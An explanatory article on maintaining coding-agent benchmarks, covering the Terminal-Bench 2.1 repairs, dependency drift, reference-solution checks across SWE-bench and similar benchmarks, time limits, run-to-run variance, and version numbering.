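*Terminal-Bench* (2026) introduced version 2.0 of the benchmark, which has 89 tasks, each with its own environment, human-written solution and tests. Before release, people and language models reviewed the tasks, and testers looked for ways to pass without doing the work. The builders also supplied prebuilt images. But the tasks can use the internet, which exposed them to outside dependencies that later changed, according to the Terminal-Bench (2026) announcement of version 2.1.

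Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited all 89 tasks and found that 28 needed repair:

| Defect | Tasks | Share of the 28 |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions and the tests disagree | 16 | 57% |
| Drift in packages, websites or other outside services | 12 | 43% |
| Too little memory, time or other resources | 8 | 29% |

Eight tasks had two kinds of defect, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The version 2.1 announcement reported only nine cases of drift.

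The team ran 19 agents, each a model paired with a program, on the original tasks and on the repaired version, 2.1. The two rankings were very similar, with a Spearman correlation of 0.958 (identical rankings would give 1). But individual scores changed by up to 12 percentage points, and some agents shifted by as many as three places. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, gained the most and climbed three places. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower on 2.1. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs helped only agents strong enough to solve them.

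Drift explains very little of the change in scores. Five tasks account for 62.7% of the total movement in pass rates among the repaired tasks, and Buchanan and colleagues label none of the five as drifted. One of them is `polyglot-c-py`, where the agent has to write a single file, `main.py.c`. Poolside explains that the test required this to be the only file in its folder. The instructions allowed an agent to compile its program there, but an agent that did so failed because the compiled file was left in the folder. After the team repaired the test, the pass rate rose from 5% to 80%.

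The published pass rates for each task allow a rough comparison by type of defect:

| Label | Tasks | Average change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drift only | 8 | −4.6 points |
| Drift, and instructions that disagree with the tests | 4 | +17.1 points |
| No drift | 16 | +21.6 points |

The repairs raised pass rates by an average of about 4.2 points across all 89 tasks. The eight tasks with drift alone reduced this average gain by 0.4 points.

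Drift may have mattered so little because agents can work around it. If a download has moved, a reference solution fails because it is a fixed script, but an agent can search for another source. Agents passed `build-pov-ray` in 75% of attempts even before the team repaired its reference solution. For most of the eight tasks, the team repaired only the reference solution, which agents never see, so small changes in pass rates on those tasks could easily be chance.

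A completion model has less freedom because it fills a gap in existing code written for a particular version of a library, and it can't install a different version. Dependency drift would probably distort the results more in a completion benchmark that runs its tests.

Drift can also make a score too high. In `overfull-hbox`, a broken build left the tests with no correct answer to compare against, so they accepted wrong outputs. The pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair, the largest drop of any task.

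According to Buchanan and colleagues, every case of drift broke the reference solution, so rerunning that solution reliably finds drift. A rerun wouldn't have exposed the fault in `polyglot-c-py`, since a test can accept the reference solution and still reject other correct answers. The Terminal-Bench team needed users' reports and records of failed attempts to find such tests.

### Reference solutions in other benchmarks

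Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, describe the conversion of more than 80 benchmarks to run in Harbor. For each one with reference solutions, contributors checked whether these passed. Some of the results for programming benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Tasks | Reference solutions that passed | Reported causes of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Bug fixing in Python | 500 | 99.2% | Four data or infrastructure errors |
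| SWE-bench Multilingual | Bug fixing in nine languages | 300 | All but one | A seasonal failure |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Longer tasks in four languages | 731 | 97% | 15 invalid reference solutions, nine timeouts |
| SWT-Bench | Writing tests that reproduce a bug | 433 | 97.7% | A fault in reading the list of tests |
| GSO | Making code faster | 102 | 87.3% | Variation in running time |

Few of the causes in this table involve environments that changed after release, although Shi and colleagues attribute such failures mostly to those changes. SWT-Bench's own script finds no tests to run for nine tasks, and GSO's timings would have varied on the day of release too. SWE-Bench Pro's grader silently rejects a correct fix if the file doesn't end with a line break. A check before release could have caught all three problems.

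For SWE-bench Verified, the contributors found four failing tasks, the Centre for Software Excellence found seven that never passed, and Epoch AI excluded 16. The count evidently depends on who runs the tasks and on what machines, so a list of failing tasks is more useful to a later team than a single percentage.

Harbor requires all reference solutions to pass, and contributors must explain each exception in writing instead of quietly dropping the task. Shi and colleagues advise benchmark builders to pin every package, system library and base image to an exact version, and to publish one container containing the whole evaluation.

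### What pinning cannot hold still

A stored image doesn't include the websites that its tests call. Even a healthy service may refuse the hundreds of simultaneous downloads that occur when a team runs a whole benchmark at once. Poolside dealt with this on seven Terminal-Bench tasks by keeping its own copies of everything those tasks download.

Another option is to disconnect the containers from the network, as Epoch AI does to stop models from looking up solutions. But then any test that needs the network fails even on correct code. Recording a website's responses and replaying them would let those tests run offline, though they would be testing against an old version of the website.

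A container uses the kernel of the computer it runs on, so correct code can pass a test on one machine and fail it on another. One task in SWE-bench Multilingual comes from tokio, a Rust library, and has a test that expects an error when the other end of a connection disappears. The kernel on Poolside's machines didn't report the event in the expected way, so the test failed on correct code. Results can also differ between Docker and a cloud service. In FeatureBench, which is a different benchmark from FeatBench, all 200 reference solutions passed in Docker, but two failed on the cloud service Modal. One crashed inside SciPy, and the other timed out during a download.

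Time limits have a larger effect on agents. More than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ran out of time. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus-2, Terminal-Bench's own program for running agents. With up to 32 times as much time, most of the gap disappeared. An agent on a slower machine, or with a slower connection to its model, gets less done in the same time.

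Buchanan and colleagues therefore gave each repaired task at least 1.5 times the resources that the reference solution and tests need. This guarantees that the task can be completed, but some agents may still run out of time. Poolside gave every Terminal-Bench task three hours, 32 processors and 48 GB of memory, so its scores are hard to compare with those obtained under the standard limits.

A "seasonal" failure was reported in SWE-bench Multilingual without an explanation, but a test that depends on the current date could cause one. For example, a test might create a ticket that expires on 31 December 2026 and check that it is still valid. The test would pass all year and then fail on 1 January, even with the same packages, because a container normally takes the date from the computer it runs on. A team can prevent this by giving the container a fixed date.

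Speed tests are harder to fix. GSO accepts a solution only if it makes the program faster, and 13 of its reference solutions don't do so consistently. Other work on the same machine can slow the program down when it is timed with or without the solution.

**Chance.** Some tests fail at random for reasons that nobody has tracked down, and most models give different answers on different attempts. The usual remedy is to run the benchmark several times, as Poolside did with four runs of each, and report the average. If single runs have a standard deviation of $s$, the average of $n$ runs has a standard error of

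$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The first five FeatBench runs had a standard deviation of 4.21 points, so their average of 37.31% has a standard error of 1.88 points. More runs would have made the average more precise, but it would still have been about 60 points too low.

### Continuous repair and version numbers

Buchanan and colleagues call the growing backlog of such faults "benchmark maintenance debt". They argue that no check before release can prevent it, because packages and websites will keep changing and new agents will find correct solutions that nobody anticipated. The usual alternatives have drawbacks. A frozen environment is repeatable but becomes less realistic, dropping faulty tasks shrinks the benchmark, and adding new tasks doesn't fix the broken ones.

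They propose continuous repair instead. For each proposed change to a task, an automatic job can rebuild the environment and run the reference solution. A language model can also review the instructions, tests and records of earlier attempts and suggest a repair, but only the human maintainers can accept it.

The human step is necessary. The automated audit flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 on the final list of repaired tasks, which gives a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%. These figures slightly overstate its accuracy, because the audit had helped to produce the list. On 34 tasks from another collection, it flagged 14, and reviewers confirmed 12 of them.

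When a task's instructions and test disagree, maintainers also have to choose which to change. The AI company Z.ai, which published its own corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0 before the official one, usually changed the instructions to say what the test requires. The official team more often changed the test to accept any correct solution. Buchanan and colleagues prefer changing the test because spelling out its requirements gives away part of the answer. But a loosened test may also accept wrong answers.

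The strongest objection to continuous repair is that it changes the test that earlier teams took. Across the 19 agents, the scores on the two versions roughly follow this line:

$$\text{score on 2.1} = 2.1 + 1.04 \times \text{score on 2.0}$$

An agent with 60% on version 2.0 can expect about 64.5% on version 2.1 without having improved at all.

Buchanan and colleagues therefore want every release to have a number, a digest for each task and a public record of what changed.

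Terminal-Bench now uses a numbering scheme that tells users what to do with their old results. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* dates version 3.0, with 74 new tasks, to July 2026 and version 4.0 to August. The Terminal-Bench announcement of version 4.0 explains the scheme:

| Which number goes up | What changed | What to do with old results |
|---|---|---|
| First (4.0.0 to 5.0.0) | The tasks, the instructions, or the agent's tools, time or memory | Run the agents again |
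| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | The tests | Grade the old attempts again |
| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Documentation, an unreliable reference solution, or the pinning of a dependency that used to move | Keep them |

Version 4.0 removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and gave every agent eight hours per task, so the major version number had to increase. Under the same versioning rules, version 2.1 should have been 3.0, because it changed some instructions and memory limits.

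Regrading old attempts saves a great deal of money, but only if someone has kept each agent's output. This is easy for a completion benchmark, where an attempt is usually a few lines of text. For Terminal-Bench, it may mean storing the files every agent left behind.

Scores also depend on how a team runs the tasks, so Epoch AI numbers the versions of its set-up. In February 2026 it upgraded its tools, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. It called the new set-up version 2.0.0, retested the most important models and removed older results from its default chart.

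The third row of Terminal-Bench's scheme has a weakness when dependencies drift. Suppose `fetchlib` 2.0 comes out in March and breaks a task, and the maintainers notice in May and pin version 1.0. Results from February and June come from the same environment and results from April don't, but the scheme would keep all three. If each team publishes its run date and a list of installed packages, others can find the April results and repeat those runs.
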